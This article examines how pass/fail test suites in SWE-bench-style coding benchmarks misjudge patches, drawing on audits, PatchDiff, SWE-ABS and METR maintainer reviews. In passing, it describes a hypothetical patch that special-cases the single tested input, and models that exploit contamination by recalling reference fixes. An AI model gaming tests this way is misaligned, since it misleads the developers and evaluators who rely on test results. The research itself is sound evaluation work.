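# Pass/fail tests and rubrics in code benchmarks: what they miss about code quality and performance

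## What a verifier decides and what code quality includes

A code benchmark is a set of programming tasks that researchers use to measure how well language models write software. Every task needs a verifier, which is any procedure that takes a proposed solution and returns a verdict or a score. The verifier is usually a test suite, a collection of short programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A suite that returns only pass or fail is a binary verifier. It takes few resources to run, and nobody has to read the code. But much of what programmers mean by good code is apparent only when someone reads the code or runs it under a load that the tests never apply.

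### The parts of a benchmark task

Early benchmarks such as HumanEval (2021) mostly asked for a self-contained function of a few lines. Repository-level benchmarks ask for a change to a large existing program. For *SWE-bench* (2023), Jimenez, Yang and colleagues built such tasks from the history of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. A GitHub user who finds a bug or wants a feature opens an issue, which is a written report. A contributor may respond with a pull request, a set of code changes that the project's maintainers can review and merge into the main codebase. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and edited the project's test files. They then ran the contributor's tests before and after applying the rest of the change, and discarded candidates that would not install or run, or in which no test went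 from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

In each task, the model gets the issue text and the codebase at its base commit, the saved version that the contributor's change builds on. It must submit a patch, a set of code changes, as its solution. It sees neither the tests nor the reference patch, the human-written change that originally solved the task. The evaluator applies the model's patch and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old codebase and pass with the reference patch, so they check for the requested change. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the reference patch, so a failure means the model's patch broke something that used to work.

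OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) announced a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software developers had screened by hand. The announcement includes a small example from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A user reports that the function `kernS`, which turns text into a mathematical expression, crashes on the input `"(2*x)/(x-1)"` because the code refers to a variable before it has a value. The original contributor added one assertion to the tests, which checks that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`. If that assertion holds and the older tests still pass, the task counts as resolved.

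The average codebase in the original SWE-bench has 438,000 lines outside its tests, spread over about 3,000 files, while the average reference patch edits 32.8 lines in 1.7 files. Every task has at least one fail-to-pass test, but only 40% have two or more. In the other 60%, only one test checks for the requested change. A median of 51 further tests cover behaviour that should not change.

The verdict is all or nothing. In the notation of *SWE-Master* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, let $\mathcal{C}'$ be the codebase after the patch, and let $V(\mathcal{C}', u)$ be 1 if test $u$ passes on it and 0 if it fails. The result $R$ for the task is

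$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } V(\mathcal{C}', u) = 1 \text{ for every } u \in \mathcal{U}_{fail} \cup \mathcal{U}_{pass} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\mathcal{U}_{fail}$ holds the fail-to-pass tests and $\mathcal{U}_{pass}$ the pass-to-pass tests. A patch that repairs half of the bug gets the same zero as a patch that repairs the bug and breaks something else, or as no valid patch at all; *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) spells this out for the official SWE-bench protocol. The rule is just as flat at the other end. Every patch that passes gets a one, whether it took five lines or five hundred.

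Evaluators add precautions against cheating. The independent evaluator Epoch AI says on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it cuts off network access and deletes any project history that comes after the issue, because that history contains the human fix.

In the original project, tests were only part of how a change was accepted, because a maintainer also had to decide to merge it. The benchmark uses the contributor's tests without the maintainer's decision, so passing is a weaker condition than being merged was.

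### False positives and false negatives

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the announcement of a benchmark from the company Cognition, describes two kinds of error that a binary verifier can make. A false positive is a bad solution that the verifier accepts, typically because the tests cover too little. In the SymPy task, a patch that recognised the one string from the issue and returned the expected expression would pass the new assertion without repairing the faulty code. A false negative is a good solution that the verifier rejects, for instance because a test requires an exact error message or function name that the issue didn't mention.

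Both definitions depend on what "good" means. Accepting a correct but unreadable patch is not an error if "good" means that the program behaves as the issue asks, but it may well be a false positive if "good" means mergeable, so that the project's maintainers would accept the patch into the main codebase. We therefore have to specify which standard a test suite should stand in for before we can state its error rate.

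### Scoring, selecting and rewarding

Verifiers are most familiar as a way to score benchmarks. The evaluator runs the verifier on each patch and reports the percentage of tasks resolved. Developers can also use a verifier to choose among several attempts at one task, or to provide the reward when they train a model.

Selecting among a model's patches works because repeated attempts at the same task vary in quality. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had the coding model Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B attempt each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified 16 times. Picking one of the 16 patches at random resolved 39.6% of the tasks. Picking with the hidden tests, which ordinary users don't have, resolved 65.6%, the most that any selector could reach. The best verifier in the comparison was a language model that graded each patch against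 a rubric, a list of separately judged criteria that another model had written after exploring the repository. Its picks resolved 54.2%, a little more than half of the possible gain over random selection. Picking with tests that a model had written for the purpose resolved 49.0%. These figures measure only whether the chosen patch passes the hidden tests, so they would not change if the rubric also led to the cleanest of several passing patches.

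In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training makes the kinds of output that earned a high reward more likely. The reward can be the verdict itself, as it is in *SWE-Master*, where the reward is the $R$ above. According to *CodeLift* (2026), a reward for passing every test has become a standard recipe for coding agents. Developers also build the training tasks much as Jimenez and colleagues built the benchmark. For the model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), developers turned software repository changes into tasks and required the verifier to fail before the reference change and pass after it.

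*CodeLift* objects that scoring every failure as zero hides the difference between a patch that is nearly correct and one that is far from correct. Partial credit based on the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how much of the work a patch has done, because one feature may have a single hard test and another a hundred trivial ones.

The harm from a wrong verdict depends on how the verdict is used. On a 500-task benchmark, one wrong verdict moves the score by 0.2 percentage points. When verdicts are used to select a patch from a batch, a false positive does harm if it displaces a good patch. Errors in training are more worrying in principle, because the verdict changes the model, and a shortcut that is rewarded once may become more frequent.

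### Four qualities of source code

The international standard ISO/IEC 25010 provides a common vocabulary for software quality. Its current edition, *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC, 2023), divides product quality into nine characteristics. Some, such as compatibility with other products, are hard to measure on a single function or repository. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving model-written code, therefore applies only four of them to source code: correctness, maintainability, performance efficiency and security.

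The standard describes correctness as the capability "to provide accurate results when used by intended users". It places correctness under functional suitability, a broader category that also covers needs users imply but don't state. Researchers, including Kadam, measure correctness with tests.

Maintainability is how effectively and efficiently the people who look after code can modify it, according to arc42's *ISO/IEC 25010*, a summary of the standard. In source code, it depends on things such as naming, structure, complexity, idiomatic style and documentation, all of which can differ between two programs with identical behaviour.

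Performance efficiency means that a product works within specified time and throughput limits and uses resources such as processor time and memory economically. This definition is hard to apply in benchmarks because a bug report like the one about `kernS` specifies no time limit. Kadam addresses this by measuring runtime and memory relative to a reference solution, which replaces the missing requirement with a comparison.

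Security is how well a product protects information, so that people and other programs get only the access they should have. Kadam looks for vulnerabilities in source code and sorts them by the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of flaw.

Kadam never combines the four into one score, which seems right, because code that does well on one can do badly on another. In BaxBench, a benchmark of back-end programs that Kadam cites, exploits succeeded on around half of each model's correct programs. In Kadam's own runs, frontier agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks of SusVibes, a benchmark of security in real repositories. Across thirteen current models, maintainability and security rose with general capability, but efficiency did not. A tester can write an exploit or a timed run as a test, as BaxBench does with exploits, but the tests that come with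 an ordinary bug fix tend to check whether the bug is fixed.

### One test, a fast function and a slow one

Of these gaps, efficiency is the easiest to show in a few lines of code. Both functions below remove repeated items from a list and keep the first occurrence of each. The loop at the end runs the same two checks on both functions.

```python
def unique_fast(items):
    seen = set()
    result = []
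    for item in items:
        if item not in seen:
            seen.add(item)
            result.append(item)
    return result

def unique_quadratic(items):
    result = []
    for item in items:
        if item not in result:
            result.append(item)
    return result

for unique in (unique_fast, unique_quadratic):
    assert unique([]) == []
    assert unique([3, 1, 3, 2, 1]) == [3, 1, 2]
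```

Both functions pass, and both deserve to, since they return the right answer for any list of whole numbers. They differ in how they find out whether an item has already appeared. Python can look an item up in a set in roughly constant time, however many items the set holds. It has to search a list from the start. With $n$ different items the second function therefore makes

$$0 + 1 + 2 + \dots + (n-1) = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

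comparisons, which is why programmers call it quadratic: twice the input means about four times the work. On the five-item list in the test it makes six comparisons. On 100,000 different numbers it makes about five billion, where the fast version makes 100,000 lookups. At a hundred million comparisons a second, that is 50 seconds against a small fraction of one.

A somewhat longer test list would not expose the slowness. A thousand different items require about half a million comparisons, which take five milliseconds at the same rate. These assertions also compare only results, so no delay short of a timeout would make them fail.

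The slow version also has advantages. It is two lines shorter, arguably easier to read, and accepts items that a Python set cannot hold, such as lists, which make the fast version raise an error. A maintainer could reasonably prefer it if the program only ever handles a dozen items. Which function is better depends on the workload, meaning the program and inputs used to measure runtime, and the test above doesn't specify a realistic one.

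### From 2% to 97%

In 2023 there was little reason to worry about the quality of passing patches because models produced so few of them. Anthropic's Claude 2, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested, resolved 1.96% of the original 2,294 tasks. It had no tools for exploring the codebase and wrote each patch from files that a search routine selected.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after finding that many of the original tasks had vague descriptions or tests that rejected valid solutions. Its model GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of the new subset with the best open-source scaffold (the program that runs the model and applies its edits), compared with 16% on the full benchmark. Part of the apparent progress therefore came from the change of tasks.

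By February 2026 the best score had reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark that month, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. An audit of tasks that models often failed found many faulty tests, and models had seen tasks or their solutions in training (contamination). Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the reference patch or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks.

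Scores nevertheless kept rising. On September 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the leaderboard in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* with 97.00%, or 485 of the 500 tasks. Six more models scored 95% or above, and the seventh-place model solved ten fewer tasks than the first. Vals AI, an evaluation company, has since archived the benchmark as saturated. Scores have clearly risen from the 1.96% of 2023, but that figure and the 97% of 2026 aren't directly comparable because both the tasks and the scaffolds changed in between.

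It is harder to say how much of the final gain in score came from skill. OpenAI's reviewers had judged 59.4% of 138 audited tasks, about 82, to be extremely difficult or impossible to solve because of flaws in the tests or the descriptions. A model that resolves 485 of 500 tasks must have passed at least 67 of those. The reviewers may have been too pessimistic, someone may have repaired some of the tests since, or the model may have known details that the issue leaves out, as contamination would produce. OpenAI's probes covered earlier models and not Claude Opus 5, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

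OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, with longer tasks but the same kind of verifier, which requires new tests to pass and existing functions to keep working. OpenAI later reported that frontier models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Kadam observes that once nearly every model passes, the tests no longer show which model's code is better.

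## Where test suites misjudge correctness

Tests often misjudge correctness, mostly because a contributor wrote them to confirm one particular change. They may reject a model's patch that solves the problem in another way, or accept one with a mistake the contributor didn't anticipate.

### How wrong patches pass

Some wrong patches pass because the tests never run the faulty code. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a SymPy patch by the coding tool CodeStory that catches an exception called `SympifyError` without defining that name. Python looks up the name only if the code in the `try` block raises an exception. No test caused one, so the patch passed.

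SWE-bench's evaluation procedure makes such gaps more common because it runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can break something that another file tests. For an issue about encoding session data in Django, a Python web framework, CodeStory's encoder passed the selected tests but was apparently incompatible with Django's existing decoder. The patch failed an existing Django test, but SWE-bench didn't run the file containing that test.

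In other cases the tests run the faulty line, but their inputs or assertions are too weak to reveal the fault. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Django task about passing a database password to another program through an environment variable. Environment variables must be strings, so the reference patch stores `str(passwd)`. A patch that stores plain `passwd` fails if the password is a number. The original test tried only the password `'secret'`, and 25 patches without the conversion passed. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a similar weakness in a task from seaborn, a plotting library. The issue concerns missing values in two inputs, `x` and `y`, but the test covers only rows in which both are missing.

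Yu and colleagues call unexecuted code a coverage gap and an inadequate check a semantic blind spot. Coverage gaps are easier to find because standard tools record which lines a test runs, but those tools would report the password line as covered.

### How correct patches fail

A correct patch can fail because the tests depend on one implementation. OpenAI found an example in pylint, a program that checks Python code. The issue was a request for pylint's diagram tool to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The contributor put part of the work into a new function, `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. A patch that reads the hints correctly with a differently named function therefore fails with an import error before any test of its behaviour runs.

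Tests can also require behaviour that the task description never mentions. A SymPy pull request fixed three separate issues with the function `nthroot_mod`, which finds roots in modular arithmetic. The benchmark task describes only one of them, but its tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI first called these narrow tests and wide tests, but now calls them overly strict tests and underspecified prompts. Describing wide tests as underspecified prompts places the fault in the task description, which is reasonable because adding the missing requirements would repair the task as effectively as deleting the extra tests.

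Contamination can hide such faults. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. The tests for one of them, a Django task, require an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't explicitly specify. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django may have added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. The same tests would reject a correct patch from a model without this knowledge.

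### PatchDiff: finding inputs on which two patches differ

If the reference patch is right, a wrong patch must behave differently from it on some input. Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff to search for such inputs automatically. For each patch that has passed the benchmark's tests, it works as follows:

1. It skips the patch if it matches the reference patch apart from comments.
2. It runs the tests with each patch applied and records the chain of function calls from a test to any function that a patch changed. The first function in the chain outside the test files becomes a target. Developers already test these functions directly, so they usually have definite expectations about them.
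3. It selects up to ten targets with the shortest chains. For each, it gives GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, both patches and the surrounding code, and instructs it to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. The model produces ten test files per target and gets two rounds to repair tests that fail with both patches.
4. It drops tests that exercise anything other than a target, then runs the rest 20 times with each patch. It keeps a test only if it passes all 20 runs with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

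In one SymPy task, a user had switched off automatic evaluation and created a point with ordinary coordinates, but SymPy raised an error saying the coordinates were imaginary. With evaluation off, the function that extracts the imaginary part returned a value that Python treats as true, whatever the input. The reference patch checks whether the imaginary part is zero, while CodeStory's patch skips the check for imaginary coordinates when evaluation is off. Both patches remove the false error and pass the benchmark's tests. PatchDiff generated a test that creates a point with an imaginary coordinate while evaluation is off. The reference patch correctly raises the error, but CodeStory's patch accepts the invalid point.

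Wang and colleagues applied PatchDiff to 877 passing patches for SWE-bench Verified from three tools: CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands. They first ran all the tests the projects' developers had written, not only those in the changed files, and ignored failures that concerned only coding conventions, such as trailing spaces. Running the full set of tests alone exposed 68 wrong patches, or 7.8%, and lowered the tools' scores by 4.5 percentage points on average.

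PatchDiff then found a difference in behaviour for 260 patches, or 29.6%. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so the researchers inspected a sample of 77 by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong, and half of those had passed every test the developers wrote. They judged 4 certainly correct and couldn't decide on the other 51, because the issues didn't say which behaviour was right. With one of these 51 patches, a plotting object loses its link to the display when a program saves and reloads it. The reference patch keeps the link, but the issue only asked for saving to stop crashing.

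If wrong patches are as common among the 260 as in the sample, about 74 of them are wrong. Another 23 failed the developers' tests without PatchDiff finding a difference. That puts the total at about 97 wrong patches out of the 877 that passed, or 11%, and they inflated the tools' scores by about six points on average. The 11% excludes undecided cases, and if all of those were wrong too, the share would be about 31%. PatchDiff also misses a difference when GPT-4o-mini fails to write a working test for it, so the 11% is probably too low.

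### SWE-ABS: strengthening the tests with wrong patches

PatchDiff checks existing patches for errors. Yu and colleagues instead try to anticipate errors and write tests for them before a patch arrives. Their system, SWE-ABS, has two stages, one for coverage gaps and one for semantic blind spots.

In the coverage stage, a language model (GPT-5 in the main experiment) reads the issue, the reference patch and the original tests, and writes additional tests. It then reviews its tests for details specific to the reference patch, such as checks for an exact error message or an ordering that the issue doesn't require, and loosens them. SWE-ABS next uses program slicing to find the code that affects a changed line or depends on it. If a patch changes the line that computes `total`, the slice includes the lines that set its inputs and the lines that later use `total`. SWE-ABS restricts the slice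 to the function or class that contains the changed line. It measures which lines of the slice the tests run, and prompts the model to write tests for the rest.

In the second stage, a model writes mutants, which are altered versions of the reference patch meant to be subtly wrong but still pass the original tests. In one task from astropy, an astronomy library, a file reader should accept the marker `NO` in any mix of upper and lower case. One mutant accepts `NO` and `no` but not `No`, and it passes because the original tests contain no mixed-case example. Three language models vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the reference. If a wrong mutant passes, SWE-ABS generates a test that rejects it. If an equivalent mutant fails, the tests are too strict, and SWE-ABS loosens them. On 100 mutants that the researchers labelled by hand, the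 models' verdicts on equivalence matched the labels 98% of the time.

Yu and colleagues collected 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%), which came from 251 of the 500 tasks. The agents' scores fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points. TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code dropped from first place to fifth, with its score falling from 78.8% to 62.2%.

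Slicing contributed little to this. The model's initial tests already rejected patches in 190 tasks. Adding tests for uncovered lines raised that to 198, and adding mutants raised it to 251. Most of the weakness was therefore in tests that ran the relevant code but didn't check it properly, or in missing cases obvious enough for a model to think of without help.

All 30 agents changed rank, but their original scores lay within 8.4 points of each other and four were tied at 71.2%, so a small correction could easily reorder them. Yu and colleagues also rescored 29 models that used the same simple command-line setup and whose original scores ranged from 8.0% to 74.4%. None moved by more than three places. Weak tests seem to make it hard to tell which of two similar agents is better, but they don't make a poor model look like a good one.

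Some of the 2,184 rejected patches are clearly wrong, though perhaps not all. For example, Django's administration page has a "Save as new" button that creates a new object, so one issue asked to show it to users with permission to add objects. An agent's patch showed it only to users with permission to both add and change objects. The original tests did not include a user with only permission to add them.

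The password example is more doubtful. In Yu and colleagues' summary, the issue is a request for a different way to pass the password and doesn't mention numeric passwords. Wang and colleagues might well have classed such a patch as undecided. The reference patch is the standard for the strengthened tests, so they can require other patches to match its incidental features. Yu and colleagues found this in 53 tasks. In one, the reference patch for the testing tool pytest shortened some displayed text to 42 characters, and a generated test required every patch to use the same limit.

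The researchers corrected the tests for those 53 tasks by hand before computing the results above. Without them, the tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2% of the total, and the average drop is 11.2 points. That is perhaps the safer figure, though it still depends on the researchers having recognised every test that was too strict.

*UTBoost* (2025), an earlier project that also generated extra tests, reported that 92 of 584 passing patches on SWE-bench Verified (15.7%) were wrong. But when Yu and colleagues ran its tests on their 11,041 patches, only 105 (about 1%) failed. The 584 patches may have come mostly from tasks with weak tests, which would explain the difference.

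Harder tasks don't necessarily come with better tests. Yu and colleagues also strengthened the tests for 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark on which the best agent had scored only 45.9%. In 97 of those tasks, the new tests rejected at least one patch that had passed the original tests. The sample included only tasks that some agent had passed, so this proportion can't be applied to the whole benchmark.

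### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI looked mainly for tests that correct patches cannot pass. It reviewed 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every problem that an engineer flagged.

OpenAI found faults in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems, or about 82. Narrow tests affected 35.5% of the 138, wide tests 18.8% and miscellaneous faults 5.1%.

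The 59.4% covers only the problems OpenAI audited, although The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* applied it to the whole benchmark. OpenAI audited only problems that a model often failed, where one would expect to find impossible tests. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, but that would be the overall share of faulty tasks only if the other 362, which the audit did not cover, were all sound. However, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, called it fairly reasonable to assume that the benchmark has no false negatives.

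OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, which started from all 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as potentially broken. Two separate reviews followed:

- AI agents investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and inspect the repository, which helped them tell a requirement that the surrounding code makes clear from one that a solver would have to guess. A researcher then made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
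- Five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed a view before they looked at the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI's summary figure of about 30% lies between the two and includes errors in both directions. Besides overly strict tests and underspecified prompts, the reviewers looked for misleading prompts and for low-coverage tests, which let incomplete patches pass. The engineers and the agents disagreed most about low coverage. It was the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agents' review.

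The filter probably missed some broken tasks, which would make 30% too low. But neither audit describes a comparison group. If the same engineers had also reviewed tasks that models usually solve, we would know how often they find serious fault with ordinary tasks. Without that rate, it is hard to tell how much of the total reflects strict reviewing rather than unusually bad tasks.

OpenAI conducted both audits, on benchmarks that rank its models against competitors'. The Decoder pointed out that a contaminated benchmark can overstate how well rivals' models perform, which gives OpenAI a possible strategic reason to retire it. That motive explains the SWE-Bench Pro audit less well, because OpenAI had to retract its own recommendation.

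*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the full SWE-Bench Pro set, which found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or narrow tests. Subtracting the low-coverage tasks from OpenAI's two totals leaves about 23% and 25%, close to the top of that range.

The company Datacurve checked SWE-Bench Pro's test verdicts on individual patches, according to ProPakistani's *New Benchmark Ends Competition Among Leading AI Models* (2026). It had 10 model configurations attempt each of 30 randomly chosen tasks three times, then used a language model to judge whether each patch solved its task. The tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time.

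The 8.5% and 24% are probably both shares of all attempts, because they add up to 32.5%, and VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that about a third of all the verdicts were wrong. If so, the tests gave a pass rate 15.5 percentage points lower than the judge did.

Datacurve has an interest in this result because it publishes a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, for which it reports error rates of 0.3% and 1.1%. Cognition also claims a lower error rate for its FrontierCode.

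### What the errors do to a score

False positives raise a score and false negatives lower it, so they partly cancel. Let $p$ be the share of a model's patches that are truly correct, $a$ the share of correct patches that the tests reject, and $b$ the share of wrong patches that they accept. The score is then

$$s = p(1-a) + (1-p)b$$

Suppose a model submits 1,000 patches, of which 600 are correct, and the tests reject 10% of the correct patches and accept 20% of the wrong ones. The tests then pass 540 correct patches and 80 wrong ones, for a score of 62%. This is only two points above the true rate of 60%, because the 60 correct patches rejected partly offset the 80 wrong ones accepted. But the tests misjudged 140 patches in total, and about 13% of the 620 passing patches are wrong.

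If 900 of the 1,000 patches are correct, the same tests pass 810 correct patches and 20 wrong ones. The score is 83%, seven points below the true rate of 90%. The table shows both cases and, in between, the case where the errors cancel exactly.

| Truly correct | Score | Wrong among passing patches | Correct among failing patches | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62% | 13% | 16% | 14% |
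| 66.7% | 66.7% | 10% | 20% | 13.3% |
| 90% | 83% | 2% | 53% | 11% |

In the middle row the score is exactly right, although more than one verdict in eight is wrong. As models improve, there are fewer wrong patches to accept and more correct ones to reject, so in the last row more than half of the failures are correct patches that the tests rejected. A model that never made a mistake would still score only 90%, and an improvement of 30 points in real correctness raises the score by only 21.

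The error rates in the example are invented, and the 19.8% measured by Yu and colleagues can't be used for $b$. It is the share of passing patches that are wrong, which corresponds to the third column. Their corrected score of 62.2% for the leading agent is also not its true score. They retested only patches that had already passed, so the correction could only lower a score, and correct patches that the original tests had rejected still counted as failures.

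The formula also treats $a$ and $b$ as the same for every model, but they vary. The strengthened tests lowered the top 30 agents' scores by 10.6 to 18.4 points. OpenHands with GPT-5 lost the least and rose from 20th place to 11th.

Test suite errors are also systematic. For example, the pylint tests that import `get_annotation` will reject almost every correct patch that uses another name, however often a model tries. Running the benchmark more times reduces random variation in the score but doesn't correct these errors.

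Even when wrong passes and wrong failures cancel out, this helps only people who use the total score. A developer who uses the tests to choose one patch gets no benefit from an opposite error on another task. Training has the same problem. If a model is rewarded for the patch that skips SymPy's check but not for a correct pylint patch, it receives two wrong signals, even though its average reward is the same as if both verdicts had been right.

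## What maintainers reject in code that passes the tests

A patch that fixes the issue correctly may still need work before a project can merge it. It might duplicate an existing function, ignore the project's style or lack documentation. METR has twice had people review patches that tests had already graded. In 2025 its own staff read 15, and in 2026 it gave 296 to project maintainers without telling them who or what wrote each one.

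### Fifteen patches from one agent

The August 2025 study covers 18 issues from two open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with eight million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool with 100,000. Maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR gave the issues to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a simple scaffold that let it edit files and run commands. The agent passed the contributors' tests, which it didn't see, in 38% of its runs (95% confidence interval ±19 points). METR excluded runs in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub.

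The staff then picked one run per task at random and reviewed 15 of the 18. Four of those 15 patches had passed the tests, but none could be merged as it stood.

In one task, the agent had to write a function that extracts part of a string by counting visible characters, so that an emoji with a skin tone, which the computer stores as several units, counts as one. Its version passed all 26 tests, and METR judged it functionally identical to the human one. However, the agent wrote its own code to count the characters when stdlib-js already had a function for that, and it added redundant type checks. Its tests, documentation and formatting also fell short. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to make the patch mergeable.

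The table converts METR's percentages into numbers of patches. Linting means automated checks for style and likely mistakes.

| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Too few tests for the new code | 10 | 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of 9 that needed it | 3 |
| Linting, formatting or type errors | 8 | 3 |
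| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 7 | 2 |

Apart from core functionality, the problems were about as common in passing patches as in failing ones, though four passing patches are too few to establish that. All 15 patches had at least three of the five problems. METR estimated that the four passing patches would take 26 minutes each to repair, about a third of the time maintainers had needed for an average issue. These repair estimates are rough guesses by people who hadn't written the original changes.

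Better instructions might have prevented some of the failures. The prompt didn't mention documentation or ask the agent to add to the project's own test suite. It did tell the agent to run any linting steps in the project, but three of the four passing patches still had formatting problems. Both projects are also large and mature, with stricter requirements than most software.

### Blind review by four maintainers

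For the March 2026 study, METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx and one on pytest. These three of the benchmark's twelve projects supply 95 of its 500 tasks. The reference patches change about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study.

The AI patches came from Epoch AI's existing runs of five models: the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR removed leftover debugging files and uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it was at the time of the issue. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and rated the patch's progress towards being mergeable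 from 0 to 100%.

METR didn't tell maintainers whether an AI or a human had written each patch, because reviewers may treat AI code differently. In a survey described in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers were less willing to accept a change without further explanation if it was written by an AI rather than a human, even when automated checks had passed. For refactors, which reorganise code without changing its behaviour, 146 respondents rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. METR's maintainers could still have guessed who wrote a patch, since AI code has recognisable patterns and they might have remembered a human patch that their project had merged.

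METR's counts for the five models add up to 265 patches that passed the tests, out of 296 AI patches. The other 31 match a separate group of failing patches that the maintainers read in a pilot and a later check. The main results therefore rest on 265 reviews, and METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 reference patches, a random half of the human solutions to the same tasks. All 47 had passed the tests, and the projects had merged them years earlier, but the maintainers accepted only 32 (about 68%).

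### Adjusting for the reference patches

If maintainers turn down a third of the patches that their own projects merged, they will presumably turn down some good AI patches too. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by the rate for reference patches:

$$\text{normalised merge rate} = \frac{\text{raw merge rate}}{0.68}$$

A model with a raw merge rate of 34% gets a normalised rate of 50%, so maintainers accepted its patches half as often as the human reference patches. This adjustment doesn't change test scores because all the reference patches pass the tests.

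After normalisation, the average merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the average test score (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points (standard error 2.2). These two gaps are enough to work out the averages behind them. If $A$ is the average test score and $M$ the average raw merge rate, then

$$A - M = 34.9 \qquad\text{and}\qquad A - \frac{M}{0.68} = 24.2$$

which gives an $M$ of about 23% and an $A$ of about 58%. The maintainers therefore rejected roughly six in ten of the patches that passed the tests. After normalisation, the shortfall is about four in ten. METR's own summary says "roughly half" even after the adjustment. The range in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), between half and two-thirds depending on the model, matches the raw rates.

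The normalised figures are less certain than their standard errors suggest, because METR treated the 68% as exact. That rate comes from only 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be from 54% to 80%. A raw 34% would normalise to 63% at the low end of that range and 43% at the high end.

Dividing by 0.68 also corrects for only one kind of mistake. It allows for good patches that maintainers reject, but assumes that they never accept a bad one. In the notation of the previous section, $a$ is 0.32 and $b$ is zero. If maintainers accepted 10% of unmergeable patches, a raw rate of 34% would mean that the share of mergeable patches was

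$$p = \frac{0.34 - 0.10}{0.68 - 0.10} \approx 0.41$$

instead of 0.50. The 10% is invented, but maintainers do merge patches that don't work as described. Of 30 merged performance fixes by coding agents that *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines, 9 brought no significant gain or made the program slower. On this count, METR's adjustment is generous to the models.

The maintainers' progress ratings make the rejections look less severe. They rated the average reference patch 90% of the way to being mergeable, and about 85% of reference patches at 80% or more. When METR counted AI patches rated above 80% as successes, the raw gap shrank from 34.9 points to 23.8. So about a third of the raw gap came from patches that the maintainers considered nearly finished.

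### Reasons for rejection

Maintainers could reject a patch for its core functionality (it didn't resolve the issue or had bugs), for breaking other code, or for its code quality, which includes verbosity and departures from the project's standards. Some rejections have no recorded reason. METR counted only the main reason for each rejection, so its breakdown probably understates quality problems, since a patch that doesn't work may also be badly written.

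The reasons changed from model to model:

- Maintainers accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also found more functional faults in patches that had passed the tests.
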